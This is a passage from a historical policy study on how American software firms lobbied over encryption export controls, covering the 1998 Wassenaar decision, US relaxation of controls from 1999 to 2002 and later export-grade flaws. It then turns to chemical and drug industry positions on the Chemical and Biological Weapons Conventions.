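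Aaron answered these critics in Bonn in October 1998, in a speech to German chambers of commerce that the US government's news service published in the USIS Washington File as *Aaron Says Encryption Protects Privacy, Commerce* (1998). He argued that if the United States wanted to dominate the market, it would drop its export controls. He said American software firms felt "particularly handicapped" because some competitors could freely export 128-bit encryption and they could not, and that some foreign firms, including German ones, used the American controls in their advertising. Aaron suggested that anyone who kept alleging a back door without evidence was probably seeking a commercial advantage.

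The speech shows how the companies' complaint could help the government. Rubinstein had used the same facts, including foreign firms' profits from American limits, to argue that controls could not work and should be dropped. Aaron treated them as a reason for other countries to adopt controls. The complaint was only that American and foreign firms faced different rules, and either dropping the American controls or extending them to other countries would have ended the difference.

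### The Vienna decision

At a meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement removed encryption from the retail part of the General Software Note and wrote a separate Cryptography Note for products sold to the public. The text is in *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, an extract published by Electronic Frontiers Australia, a civil liberties group that had campaigned against the change since the summer. To qualify for the new exemption, a product had to be on general retail sale, which now included sale by download, and its shared secret key could be no longer than 64 bits. Buyers had to be able to install the product themselves but not easily alter its encryption, and the supplier had to give the authorities technical details on request.

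| Product | Before December 1998 | After December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Other encryption products, up to 56 bits | Controlled | Free |
| Other encryption products, above 56 bits | Controlled | Controlled |
| Mass-market software, up to 64 bits | Free | Free |
| Mass-market software, above 64 bits | Free | Controlled |
| Mass-market hardware, up to 64 bits | Controlled | Free |
| Mass-market hardware, above 64 bits | Controlled | Controlled |
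| Public-domain software | Free | Free |

The table gives the Wassenaar rules, which some members had already exceeded in their national law. Members also removed controls on digital signatures, DVD players, some pay-television equipment and cordless home telephones, whatever their key length. Public-domain software remained exempt, so people could still distribute the free version of PGP. The main new restriction was on mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, a market in which foreign companies had an advantage over Microsoft. Serious online commerce already used 128-bit keys.

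The US and German governments gave conflicting accounts of the result. In the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), Aaron said that the agreement went "a long way toward leveling the playing field for exporters". The Commerce Department said that members had closed "a significant loophole". Five days later the German economics ministry announced that members had relaxed the controls, in a press release that the lawyer Christopher Kuner translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998). The ministry also reported that "certain states" had demanded special treatment for key-recovery products and had failed to get it. A spokesman for the German export office conceded "a certain tightening" for some software, according to IT World Canada's *Groups condemn Wassenaar crypto pact*.

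Each account was partly true, because the governments started from different rules. Australia had never applied the mass-market exemption to encryption, so its officials could fairly call the new text a relaxation. For Canada, which had applied the exemption in full, the same text was a new restriction on software. Aaron clearly lost on key recovery, the main aim of American policy two years earlier, but he won on the point that mattered most to his argument about exporters.

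The public had little chance to influence the outcome. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Public Statement* (1998) covered encryption in part of one sentence, about "modernization" that was "mindful of security interests". The first details came from interviews with Aaron, and campaigners spent several days telephoning officials in different countries to find out whether he was right.

### The time limit and national discretion

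The German ministry said the 64-bit limit on mass-market software would lapse after two years unless all members agreed to renew it, a condition missing from the American announcement. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statements of Understanding and Validity Notes* confirm this and give the date as 3 December 2000. Members promised only to review the 56-bit limit on other products by then, so that limit would stay unless they agreed to change it.

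A rule on the control list normally stays as long as one member wants to keep it, but the 64-bit limit needed every member's consent to be renewed, so any one of them could end it. Harris (1999) pointed this out in *Wassenaar question*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, after finding the condition in a Canadian government notice. He could not imagine Germany agreeing to a renewal. Members later removed the limit.

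National discretion weakened the limit even while it lasted. Members did not have to require a separate licence for each sale, and they could decide for themselves whether sending software over the internet counted as an export. Reinsch told Congress that the United States and most other members still permitted exports above 64 bits after a national review. A government that disliked the new rule could obey it by approving every application. Shehadeh concluded that the Arrangement, which was not binding, could not work without a means of enforcement, since European members had little incentive to restrict a growing industry. Diffie and Landau, however, called the decision a coup for the Clinton administration, which believed that countries without controls would now impose them, and wrote that the restrictions had seemed likely to last.

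### The Internet Architecture Board's objection

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the internet's technical design, objected on 18 December, jointly with the group that manages internet standards. They argued in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) that the restrictions would hurt small countries most, because these might lack the customers or experts to develop their own encryption. They said the restrictions would also hurt people in countries with strong encryption, who had to communicate with people who lacked it.

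They also argued that 64-bit keys were too weak. A company or criminal gang could break one in less than a day for about $2,500, after a modest investment in equipment. On the same estimate, breaking a 56-bit key would cost about $10, and breaking a 90-bit key, the minimum that independent cryptographers had recommended, would cost about $168 billion. The limit left ordinary customers exposed to thieves with a few thousand dollars, as well as to governments, which had far more to spend.

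The board's objection carries some weight as evidence because it did not simply follow industry. Two months earlier it had criticised the "private doorbell", a compromise that several companies had offered the government. A network gateway would encrypt messages, and an administrator could give police readable copies. The board thought this would leave messages open to attack from inside an organisation. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had made doorbell products easier to export.

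### Why a company might support a common rule

Equal treatment can matter a lot to a company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American software firm earns 100 a year abroad if no country controls encryption. If every producing country applies the same control, the firm earns 80, because some customers go without but none can switch to a foreign rival. If only the United States controls encryption, the firm earns 40.

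The firm prefers repeal. If repeal is impossible, it should support a common rule, which raises its foreign earnings from 40 under the American rule to 80. Foreign firms, by contrast, do best when the control binds only their American competitors.

In practice a firm rarely knows whether repeal is possible, and it may have to choose between campaigning for repeal and campaigning for a common rule. If it works for repeal and has a probability *p* of success, it can expect to earn 40 + 60*p*. If it works for a common rule and has a probability *q* of success, it can expect to earn 40 + 40*q*. The common rule is the better choice only if *q* is more than one and a half times *p*. Even if a common rule were certain, the firm should work for repeal if the chance of repeal is above two in three.

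Weak enforcement makes the common rule even less attractive. Suppose foreign governments sign the agreement but approve nearly every export, so the American firm earns 50 instead of 80. The firm should then prefer to work for repeal even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in six. A company's support for an international rule therefore depends on both what the rule requires and how the company expects other governments to apply it.

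### Did the companies ask for wider controls?

The public record suggests that American companies did not ask for tighter encryption controls abroad. On the day of the decision, Reuters' *U.S. claims success in curbing encryption trade* (1998) reported that Microsoft, Intel and other companies had complained about the lack of restrictions abroad, but that the industry wanted Washington to relax or repeal its own rules and "has not asked for tighter controls in other countries". Rubinstein had also called for a level playing field and objected to "unilateral" controls, but he opposed the controls themselves and recommended bills that would free most American mass-market encryption.

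One trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, came closer to Aaron's position when it warned in March 1998 that "absent multi-lateral consensus" American firms could not compete abroad (CCIA, 1998). But it was announcing that it had joined Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition formed to oppose new restrictions on encryption, and it called the government's approach "doomed to fail", so it was probably not asking for such a consensus.

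The coalition's behaviour after the Vienna meeting is the best test of whether its members wanted a common rule. The meeting produced one, but five months later the coalition's director, Ed Gillespie, told the House committee that American manufacturers still could not compete on a level playing field. He urged Congress to pass the SAFE bill, which would have lifted most of the controls, and pointed out that anyone with a computer could download 128-bit PGP in 47 seconds.

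The example would predict this. More than 250 House members had sponsored the bill, a majority but too few to override the veto Clinton had threatened. Repeal looked possible, while the Vienna agreement was loose and temporary. Companies may have said different things in private, and they had been in regular talks with the administration since March 1998. Still, a firm that expected to gain from Aaron's campaign had little reason to keep fighting the result.

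The administration was also inconsistent about whether export controls were hurting American companies. Aaron told foreign audiences that the controls handicapped American firms and presented the Vienna agreement as a remedy. At home, the Bureau of Export Administration reported that claims of widespread foreign competition did "not appear to be entirely accurate" and that American firms still dominated the market. It had approved 1,575 applications to export encryption in the 1998 fiscal year, worth about $2 billion, and refused 13. Those figures don't include customers who never asked an American firm for a price.

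The administration soon used the agreement as another argument against the companies' bill. Reinsch told the committee in May 1999 that SAFE would breach the country's "international export control obligations". He had said the same of an earlier version in 1997, but the United States had since persuaded 32 other governments to agree to the control that the bill would abolish. Ronald Lee of the Justice Department warned at the same hearing that abolishing American controls would "severely hamper" those governments' efforts against terrorism and organised crime.

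## Why encryption controls were relaxed, 1998 to 2002

The Clinton administration warned Congress that the Wassenaar agreement was an obstacle to abolishing encryption controls, but four months later it announced that it would give up most of them. By June 2002 American companies could sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world, although the government still reviewed products first and kept tighter rules on sales to some foreign governments. Companies had campaigned hard for the change, but events outside their control also helped, including a student's lawsuit and a spying scandal in Europe.

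### Americans for Computer Privacy

On 4 March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations launched Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-led coalition. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history of the debate in Congress, lists Microsoft, America Online, the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America among the coalition's members.

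The FBI had given these groups a common cause. In September 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate committee that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into encryption products, including imported ones. Until then the administration had restricted only exports. Vice President Al Gore said Freeh's view was not administration policy, but the House Intelligence Committee approved a similar requirement. CCIA, an original member of the coalition, accused the FBI of threatening to break a promise not to impose domestic controls.

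The coalition began a television campaign in July 1998, with advertisements that asked viewers whether they would give the government the keys to their homes. In *Media Campaign Helps Inform Congressional Action on Encryption*, the Senate's Republican leader, Lott (1998), praised the campaign and listed the coalition's advisers, who included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former director of the FBI. Another adviser, John Deutch, had urged a tougher line on exports when he was CIA director. InternetNews' *Ad Campaign Launched To Fight Encryption Limits* reported that online advertisements let people enter their postcode to learn how to contact their representatives. The coalition did not disclose what it spent.

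Lott also told the Senate that more than $60 billion was "at stake" by 2000, a figure the industry had been using since 1995.

Civil liberties groups welcomed the coalition but wanted more than its members did. In a joint statement on the day of the launch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for repeal "for everyone, not simply mass-market producers" (EFF 1998). They also objected that every encryption bill then before Congress would make some uses of encryption a crime.

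Some companies cooperated with the administration while lobbying against it. Eleven firms, including Apple, IBM and RSA, had formed the Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996 to develop products that met the government's terms. It grew to more than fifty members, some of which later joined Americans for Computer Privacy. Network Associates, which had bought Philip Zimmermann's company, got around the export rules, which did not cover printed books. A Swiss company rebuilt the PGP encryption program from a book, without technical help from Network Associates, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name.

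### The SAFE bill and the September announcement

The coalition supported the SAFE bill, which Representative Bob Goodlatte reintroduced in February 1999. By 23 July five House committees had approved versions of it. Diffie and Landau write that the bill was headed for a vote of the full House when the administration gave in, but the versions conflicted. Those from the Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations Committees would have loosened export controls, while those from the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees would have given the president more power to restrict exports. The Rules Committee received all five and took no further action.

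The bill had 257 co-sponsors, 33 short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto in a full House. An override would also have required two-thirds of the Senate.

Opinion was shifting in the Senate too. John McCain, who had sponsored a bill in 1997 to encourage key recovery, proposed in April 1999 to free 64-bit products at once and 128-bit products by 2002. John Kerry, a former prosecutor on the Intelligence Committee, announced on 10 June that he had changed his mind. He had hoped that caution would slow the spread of encryption abroad, but no longer believed the United States could control the market alone. He also thought American security would benefit if foreigners used American products. His statement is in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002).

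On 16 September 1999 Vice President Gore announced that key length would no longer decide whether companies could export most encryption products. Diffie and Landau think the administration moved when it did to avoid a law that would have taken away its control over the decision. A later president could reverse a regulation without Congress, so civil liberties groups kept asking for a statute after the companies were satisfied.

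Five days after Gore's announcement, President Clinton sent Congress a bill that no member introduced in that Congress. It would have protected police access to encryption keys held by third parties, let police keep their decryption methods out of court and given an FBI technical centre $80 million over four years.

### What the new rules freed and what the government kept

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the new policy into effect on 14 January 2000. An exporter's obligations now depended mainly on the type of product and customer. The most favoured products were "retail" ones, which the public could buy or download freely, which needed little support from the seller, and whose encryption users could not easily change. Ordinary operating systems and small office routers qualified as retail, but large routers and switches for high-volume networks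 did not.

| Product | Private customers | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Retail products | Free after review | Free after review |
| Other finished products, such as large routers | Free after review | Licence required |
| Publicly available source code | Free after notice | Free after notice |

The table leaves out the seven countries accused of supporting terrorism, where the bans remained. American companies could also send any encryption product to their own foreign subsidiaries without a review.

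In a review, the exporter gave the government a technical description of the product. If the exporter heard nothing within 30 days, it could start selling to private customers, though the Bureau could pause the 30-day period by asking for more information. The government so learned how each product worked before foreigners used it, and Reinsch, the Commerce Department official, later gave this as a reason for loosening the rules. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, he told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, officials preferred them to buy American products rather than Israeli, Russian or French ones that the officials knew nothing about.

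The rules for government customers protected the NSA's main work, listening to foreign states. A company offering a non-retail program for download had to block foreign governments' internet addresses and make each customer confirm that the program was not for government use. A foreign telephone company could use any American product to serve the public, but it needed a licence to use a non-retail product in a service built for a government. Diffie and Landau report continuing friction over where to draw the line, for example with partly state-owned telephone companies. They also point out that national communications systems were the main target of American eavesdropping, which explains why large network equipment could not count as retail.

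These limits affected a substantial minority of products. The Bureau of Export Administration reviewed 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits between January and September 2000 and classed 65 per cent as retail, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). That left about 377 items outside the retail category.

The Wassenaar agreement did not prevent the United States from relaxing its encryption controls. The United States kept mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits on its control list, as it had promised, and then allowed companies to export them under a standing exception. It could do this without reopening the negotiations because the agreement let each country decide which exports to allow, a discretion that had also made the 1998 agreement weak in other countries.

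In June 2000 the EU's Council of Ministers announced the end of encryption export controls within the EU and for close trading partners, including the United States. The Bureau had already promised in January to protect American exporters if this happened. On 17 July the administration announced that companies could sell encryption products to any customer, including governments, in the 15 EU states and eight other countries. They could ship as soon as they notified the Bureau, and even large routers qualified. Only specialised code-breaking tools still needed a licence for those countries. Washington had spent two years asking Europe to tighten its rules so that firms could compete equally, but now loosened its own to match Europe's.

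American rules kept the 64-bit limit on mass-market products for about 18 months after its original Wassenaar expiry date of December 2000. In June 2002 the Commerce Department's renamed Bureau of Industry and Security let companies export stronger mass-market products to most countries without a licence, again after a 30-day review. Senator Judd Gregg had called for new controls on encryption a few weeks after the attacks of September 2001, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

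### How much the controls cost

The companies' case depended heavily on estimates of lost business. In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group in Washington, estimated that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Its lead researcher, Erik Olbeter, called this the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*).

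The estimate covered much more than encryption sales, including slower growth in industries that relied on encryption, savings that businesses missed because they did not trust the internet, and indirect effects across the economy. These losses may have been real, but estimating them required guessing what businesses would have done with better security. According to a news item in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998), the top figure rose to $140 billion if the government also required key escrow, which implies $44 billion for escrow alone. The same item gives a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $200 million to $2 billion a year, or at most $10 billion over five years.

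Even an accurate figure for lost sales would overstate the cost to the country, according to *Export Controls*, a study for Congress (Elwell, 2000). When a company loses an export order, its workers and equipment can make something else, though usually something less valuable. Buyers at home may also pay less for goods that the company cannot sell abroad. But a country that exports less can afford fewer imports. Elwell used studies of other trade barriers to estimate that the overall loss was probably between 5 and 35 per cent of the lost sales.

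Elwell applied these percentages to all American controls on dual-use goods. An earlier study had estimated the lost sales at $10 billion to $40 billion in 1995.

- The lowest estimate of the loss is 5 per cent of $10 billion, or $500 million.
- The highest is 35 per cent of $40 billion, or $14 billion, which was about 0.2 per cent of the American economy.
- Elwell thought that $2 billion to $4 billion was most likely.

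If the Economic Strategy Institute's $35 billion had all been lost sales, the same percentages would reduce it to between $1.75 billion and $12.25 billion over five years.

However, the percentages may be too low for software. A factory saves steel and labour when it does not build a machine tool, but a software company saves almost nothing when it sells one fewer copy of a finished program, so it loses nearly the whole price. This difference shrinks over time, because a company with fewer customers hires fewer programmers, who then work elsewhere. Elwell's method also leaves out the harm to people whose data was less secure.

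Elwell also considered whether export controls could permanently slow economic growth by shrinking the markets that high-tech firms need to pay for research. He found the evidence too uncertain to rely on. American income per person had grown by about 1.8 per cent a year for 125 years, through many changes in trade policy.

### The survey of foreign products

The companies also had to show that foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Kerry quoted its figures on the day he announced his change of mind. The study was a joint project of George Washington University and Network Associates, which employed two of the five researchers. Americans for Computer Privacy paid part of the cost.

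The team updated an older survey by Trusted Information Systems, which had listed 656 foreign products in December 1997. They posted requests on mailing lists and searched trade magazines, but found most of the new products on the web. The search took three weeks. At least 167 of the 805 foreign products in the updated survey, about a fifth, used encryption stronger than 56-bit DES. Of the 805, 139 came from Britain and 104 from Germany.

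The count probably missed some products, as the researchers acknowledged, which strengthens the companies' argument that encryption was widely available. It also makes the reported 22 per cent growth less reliable, because a longer search finds more products even if companies have launched no new ones. Mexico, for example, went from one product to six because the team discovered a company founded in 1996, more than a year before the previous count.

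The survey counted products but did not measure how many people used them. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. They based this on examples that Network Associates had bought or downloaded over the years, and they published no test results.

Individual companies provide better evidence of commercial harm. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, made software that added strong encryption to 40-bit American browsers, and within four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American limit had helped Brokat win a business much larger than encryption alone. These figures come from a committee that advised the president on exports and included members from industry and the police.

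Check Point, an Israeli company, is a weaker example. It led the world market for firewalls, which protect networks from intruders, with 23 per cent of sales in 1997. But it earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States, where export controls cannot explain its success because its American rivals could sell encryption of any strength there.

### The licensing figures

The government's own evidence made the controls look mild. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) gives the licensing results for fiscal year 1999, and the following report gives those for fiscal year 2000.

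| Applications to export encryption | Fiscal 1999 | Fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | 1,749 | 1,094 |
| Approved | 1,517 ($3.7 billion) | 842 ($1.9 billion) |
| Refused | 20 ($13 million) | 9 ($3 million) |
| Returned without a decision | 212 ($202 million) | 243 ($160 million) |

In 1999 the Bureau refused about 1.1 per cent of applications, which made up 0.3 per cent of the total value of all applications. The applications it returned without a decision were worth about fifteen times as much as those it refused. Some of the returned applications may have been incomplete or unnecessary, and the figures do not show how many exporters gave up.

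Like the 1998 figures, these leave out foreign customers who never asked an American firm for a price. An exporter who knew the Bureau would refuse a product had no reason to apply. If a company weakened its product to avoid the controls, the sale counted as a success even if the customer was less safe.

The companies' estimates of these hidden losses could not be checked. The Bureau published exact figures, but they left out most of the people the controls had discouraged. Still, the low refusal rate shows that companies could already make many valuable sales legally, so claims that the controls shut them out of foreign markets went too far.

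### Causes other than the companies' campaign

Jarvis and Martin asked 11 participants why the government had abandoned key escrow in about 1997. Most cited industry's warning that foreigners would not buy products that the American government could unlock. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, recalled that nobody examined this claim closely, because nobody relied on the NSA for market research. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, thought instead that the court cases had mattered most.

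The participants were speaking more than twenty years later, about a decision made before the one in 1999. Even so, it carries weight that Baker and Reinsch gave the companies so much credit, because they had defended the government's policy, while the companies had an obvious reason to claim credit.

By 1999 the courts were a greater threat to the export controls than they had been in 1997. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a program that turned a freely exportable type of function into an encryption method that required an export licence. He sued the government in 1995 for the right to publish it. A federal judge ruled in his favour against both the munitions rules and the Commerce Department rules that replaced them. On 6 May 1999 an appeals court agreed that the Constitution's guarantee of free speech protected his source code.

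Another federal judge had reached the opposite conclusion in a similar case in 1998, and the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government, after issuing the new rules, persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. This avoided the risk of a Supreme Court defeat.

Bernstein's case helps explain why the January 2000 rule let anyone publish source code on the internet after emailing the code's address to the Bureau. This change removed the restriction that the courts were most likely to strike down. The case explains less about why controls on finished products were relaxed, since companies usually sold these without showing customers the source code.

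Open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change, gave the government another reason to relax controls. Export controls worked best when a single manufacturer owned a program and could apply for a licence. By then, volunteers in many countries were writing programs together, and if an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. An earlier draft of the rule did not exempt open-source code, and the Bureau added the exemption after companies and privacy groups complained.

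European distrust mattered more in 2000 than in 1999. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an eavesdropping network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans suspected that it stole commercial secrets. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, later acknowledged that this was part of its purpose, although the government denied passing secrets to American companies. Diffie and Landau believe the scandal united European governments behind stronger encryption. This helps to explain the EU's decision of June 2000, which led to the American response in July. But Germany had resisted American policy before the report appeared, and European software firms also stood to gain from free exports.

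Diffie and Landau suggest that military purchasing also played a part. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but export controls discouraged companies from putting strong encryption into it. This account is plausible, but Diffie and Landau quote no official who gave this reason, and the Defense Department publicly opposed both the SAFE bill and McCain's bill in 1999. The intelligence agencies may simply have cared less by then. The administration's proposals had come to focus on helping the police, so they offered less to agencies that wanted to intercept foreign messages in bulk. Diffie and Landau say that these agencies stopped defending the proposals so loudly.

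Presidential politics is harder to separate from commercial pressure. Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular. The industry already had access to the White House. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, recalled meeting Clinton at a Democratic fundraiser in California in late 1997. By his account, the president said that Bidzos had the better argument but the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were urging caution.

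Commercial pressure best explains why companies became free to sell finished encryption products to private customers. The courts had not required this, and civil liberties groups, which had opposed the controls for years with little effect on commercial exports, could not have won it alone. People with no products to sell also supported the change, including the National Research Council's panel, which had recommended in 1996 that controls be relaxed gradually. Relaxation went faster than the panel had proposed, but controls stayed tighter on large network equipment and sales to governments, where the NSA had most to lose.

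### Export-grade encryption

The controls had lasting effects on internet security. To comply, American companies had built weak "export-grade" modes into browsers and web servers, with secret keys of 40 bits and public keys of 512 bits. Websites with foreign customers had to accept these modes. After 2000, companies could sell strong encryption almost everywhere, but many programs and servers kept the weak modes because they still worked and an old browser might need them.

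In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA and their colleagues announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could intercept a browser's request for a secure connection and change it to ask for export-grade encryption. If the server still supported that mode, it replied with a 512-bit public key. Because of programming errors, browsers from Apple and others accepted the weak key even though they had not requested export-grade encryption. The attacker could then use about $100 of rented computing time to work out the private key and read the traffic. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

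When the researchers announced the flaw, more than a third of the secure web servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including one that served the NSA's public website.

Two months later researchers announced Logjam, which exploited the 512-bit limit on another public-key method that Whitfield Diffie had helped to invent. After a week of preparation they could break individual connections in about a minute, and about 7 per cent of the million most popular websites were open to the attack. The researchers demonstrated both flaws but did not report any thefts, so the known harm is exposure to attack. Programmers share the blame for leaving old code in place for so long, but without the export rules they would not have needed to write the weak modes.

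A third flaw, DROWN, followed in March 2016. It let attackers use 40-bit export encryption in an obsolete 1990s protocol to break modern connections to the same server. The researchers decrypted one such connection in under eight hours for $440, and one third of all secure web servers were vulnerable. The attack could work even if the victim's browser was up to date and contained no export-grade encryption.

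## Chemical and drug companies in two weapons treaties, 1992 to 2001

The American chemical industry campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into its factories. The treaty, which negotiators finished in September 1992, bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons. A few years later, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Drug and biotechnology companies opposed much of the plan, and in July 2001 the United States rejected all of it.

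### Why the chemical industry supported a ban

Some American companies that made poison gas in the First World War later lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, traces the industry's change of attitude to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

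In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members came to own more than 90 per cent of American chemical capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The companies no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They expected a better treaty if they helped to write it, and they knew how bad it would look to oppose a ban.

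Checking that countries obeyed the ban was the difficult part, because many civilian chemicals can easily be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be converted to mustard agent in one step. Inspectors would therefore have to visit ordinary factories, which earlier arms treaties had hardly affected.

In 1989 trade associations from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Western Europe jointly promised to work for a ban on chemical weapons, and an industry forum then met regularly in Geneva to advise the diplomats. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked for wider inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft rules covered plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations wanted random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients.

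The industry's proposal to extend inspections would have made cheating harder and put more of the companies' foreign competitors under the same rules. The negotiators extended the inspections, but by less than the industry had asked. The US government liked the idea at first, then helped to narrow it because it wanted to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites. Some developing countries also worried about the burden on their young chemical industries.

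### Inspections and trade secrets

Companies worried most that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. Industry experts helped to develop "managed access", under which the host government negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see. A company can cover sensitive equipment, but the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way. For routine visits to many sites, the government and the inspecting body also agree on ground rules in advance.

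The treaty requires more of plants that make more dangerous chemicals. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, William Reinsch of the Commerce Department estimated that about 2,000 American plant sites would have to report, and that more than nine in ten of them would only have to fill in a three-page form (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). Makers of explosives, plastics and beer were exempt. Fred Webber, the association's president, testified that companies had repeatedly tested the inspection rules and that protecting confidential information had been their "top priority".

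Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same hearing that these protections could fail. In a government trial at a rocket propellant plant, her colleagues collected samples outside the building and learned the ingredients and much of the production process, all of which was classified. Reinsch replied that escorts had procedures for controlling the equipment. Bailey answered that a spy could secretly collect a sample and analyse it elsewhere.

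The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited seven of the first American companies to be inspected. All seven believed they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). But seven is a small sample, and a company might never notice the kind of theft that Bailey described.

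### The price of staying outside

The treaty also limits trade between members and non-members, with stricter limits for more dangerous chemicals.

| Chemicals | Civilian use | Exports to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their final-stage ingredients | Low or none | Banned |
| Schedule 2: other potential weapons and key ingredients | Low to moderate | Allowed for three years if the buyer's government certifies a permitted use, then banned |
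| Schedule 3: older weapons and more distant ingredients | High | Allowed with a certificate, with stricter limits possible after five years |
| Other organic chemicals | High | No limit |

The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007) describes these limits mainly as a penalty for countries that refuse to join. They affect a non-member's exporters as well as its importers, since members may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members after the first three years. American negotiators had insisted on the penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush, but by 1997 the United States had not ratified the treaty, and the penalties were about to apply to American companies.

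The industry estimated that staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would put $600 million in sales at risk each year, and the White House Working Group on the convention used this figure to promote the treaty in *Industry strongly supports CWC*. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's annual chemical exports of more than $60 billion. As in the encryption debate, the estimate came from companies that wanted a particular decision.

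Inspections looked cheap by comparison. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of commercial sites a year and put the cost of a typical one at $54,000, or about $2.2 million a year. Even if all 40 cost $107,000, as much as the most expensive case the auditors found, the total would be $4.3 million. These sums leave out record-keeping and any secrets lost, but the industry's $600 million estimate could be far too high and still exceed them.

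The trade penalties help explain how hard the industry lobbied in 1997. In April of that year, about 40 senior executives, including executives from Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, signed a letter urging the Senate to approve the treaty. The penalties cannot explain why the industry first supported a ban, because its support began in 1978, long before the treaty existed.

Smaller companies were less united. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, pointed out that the association had 191 members, while he thought the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, argued that big companies cope well with regulation, which then keeps smaller rivals out of the market. The Office of Technology Assessment had also found that reporting would burden small firms proportionately more. But many of the businesses opponents mentioned had no obligations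 under the treaty. A vice president of the small-business federation NFIB told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark reprinted in *Business backs the CWC*, that the federation did not oppose the treaty and no longer expected it to affect its members.

Critics also suspected the industry's motives. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association might support the treaty because it hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful, and Reinsch testified that the treaty would not require Washington to relax its controls on Iran or Libya. But the suspicion had some basis, because the Office of Technology Assessment had written in 1993 that the treaty might eventually ease trade with member countries then under strict American controls, and that this gave the industry a strong incentive to support it.

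The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force. Webber said the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing. The chemical companies got a version of the level playing field that software companies had talked about, but with inspections and trade penalties to enforce it.

### What the drug companies objected to

The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of checking compliance. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the treaty. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants, and allowed inspectors to investigate accusations of cheating. It would also have allowed visits without an accusation, either to randomly chosen sites or to clear up questions about a declaration.

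The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main drug industry group, accepted declarations and investigations but opposed the other visits. It feared the loss of secrets, damage to companies' reputations and extra costs. Drug companies had also had a bad experience in February 1994, when the State Department mishandled a visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement.

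Even for investigations, PhRMA wanted to require approval from three-quarters of the protocol's governing council. The Clinton administration preferred a simple majority, while some governments wanted investigations to proceed unless the council voted to stop them. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, explains that the industry assumed no legitimate company would ever give cause for an investigation. The drug companies were therefore willing to accept investigations, though they rejected the inspections that might actually reach their plants.

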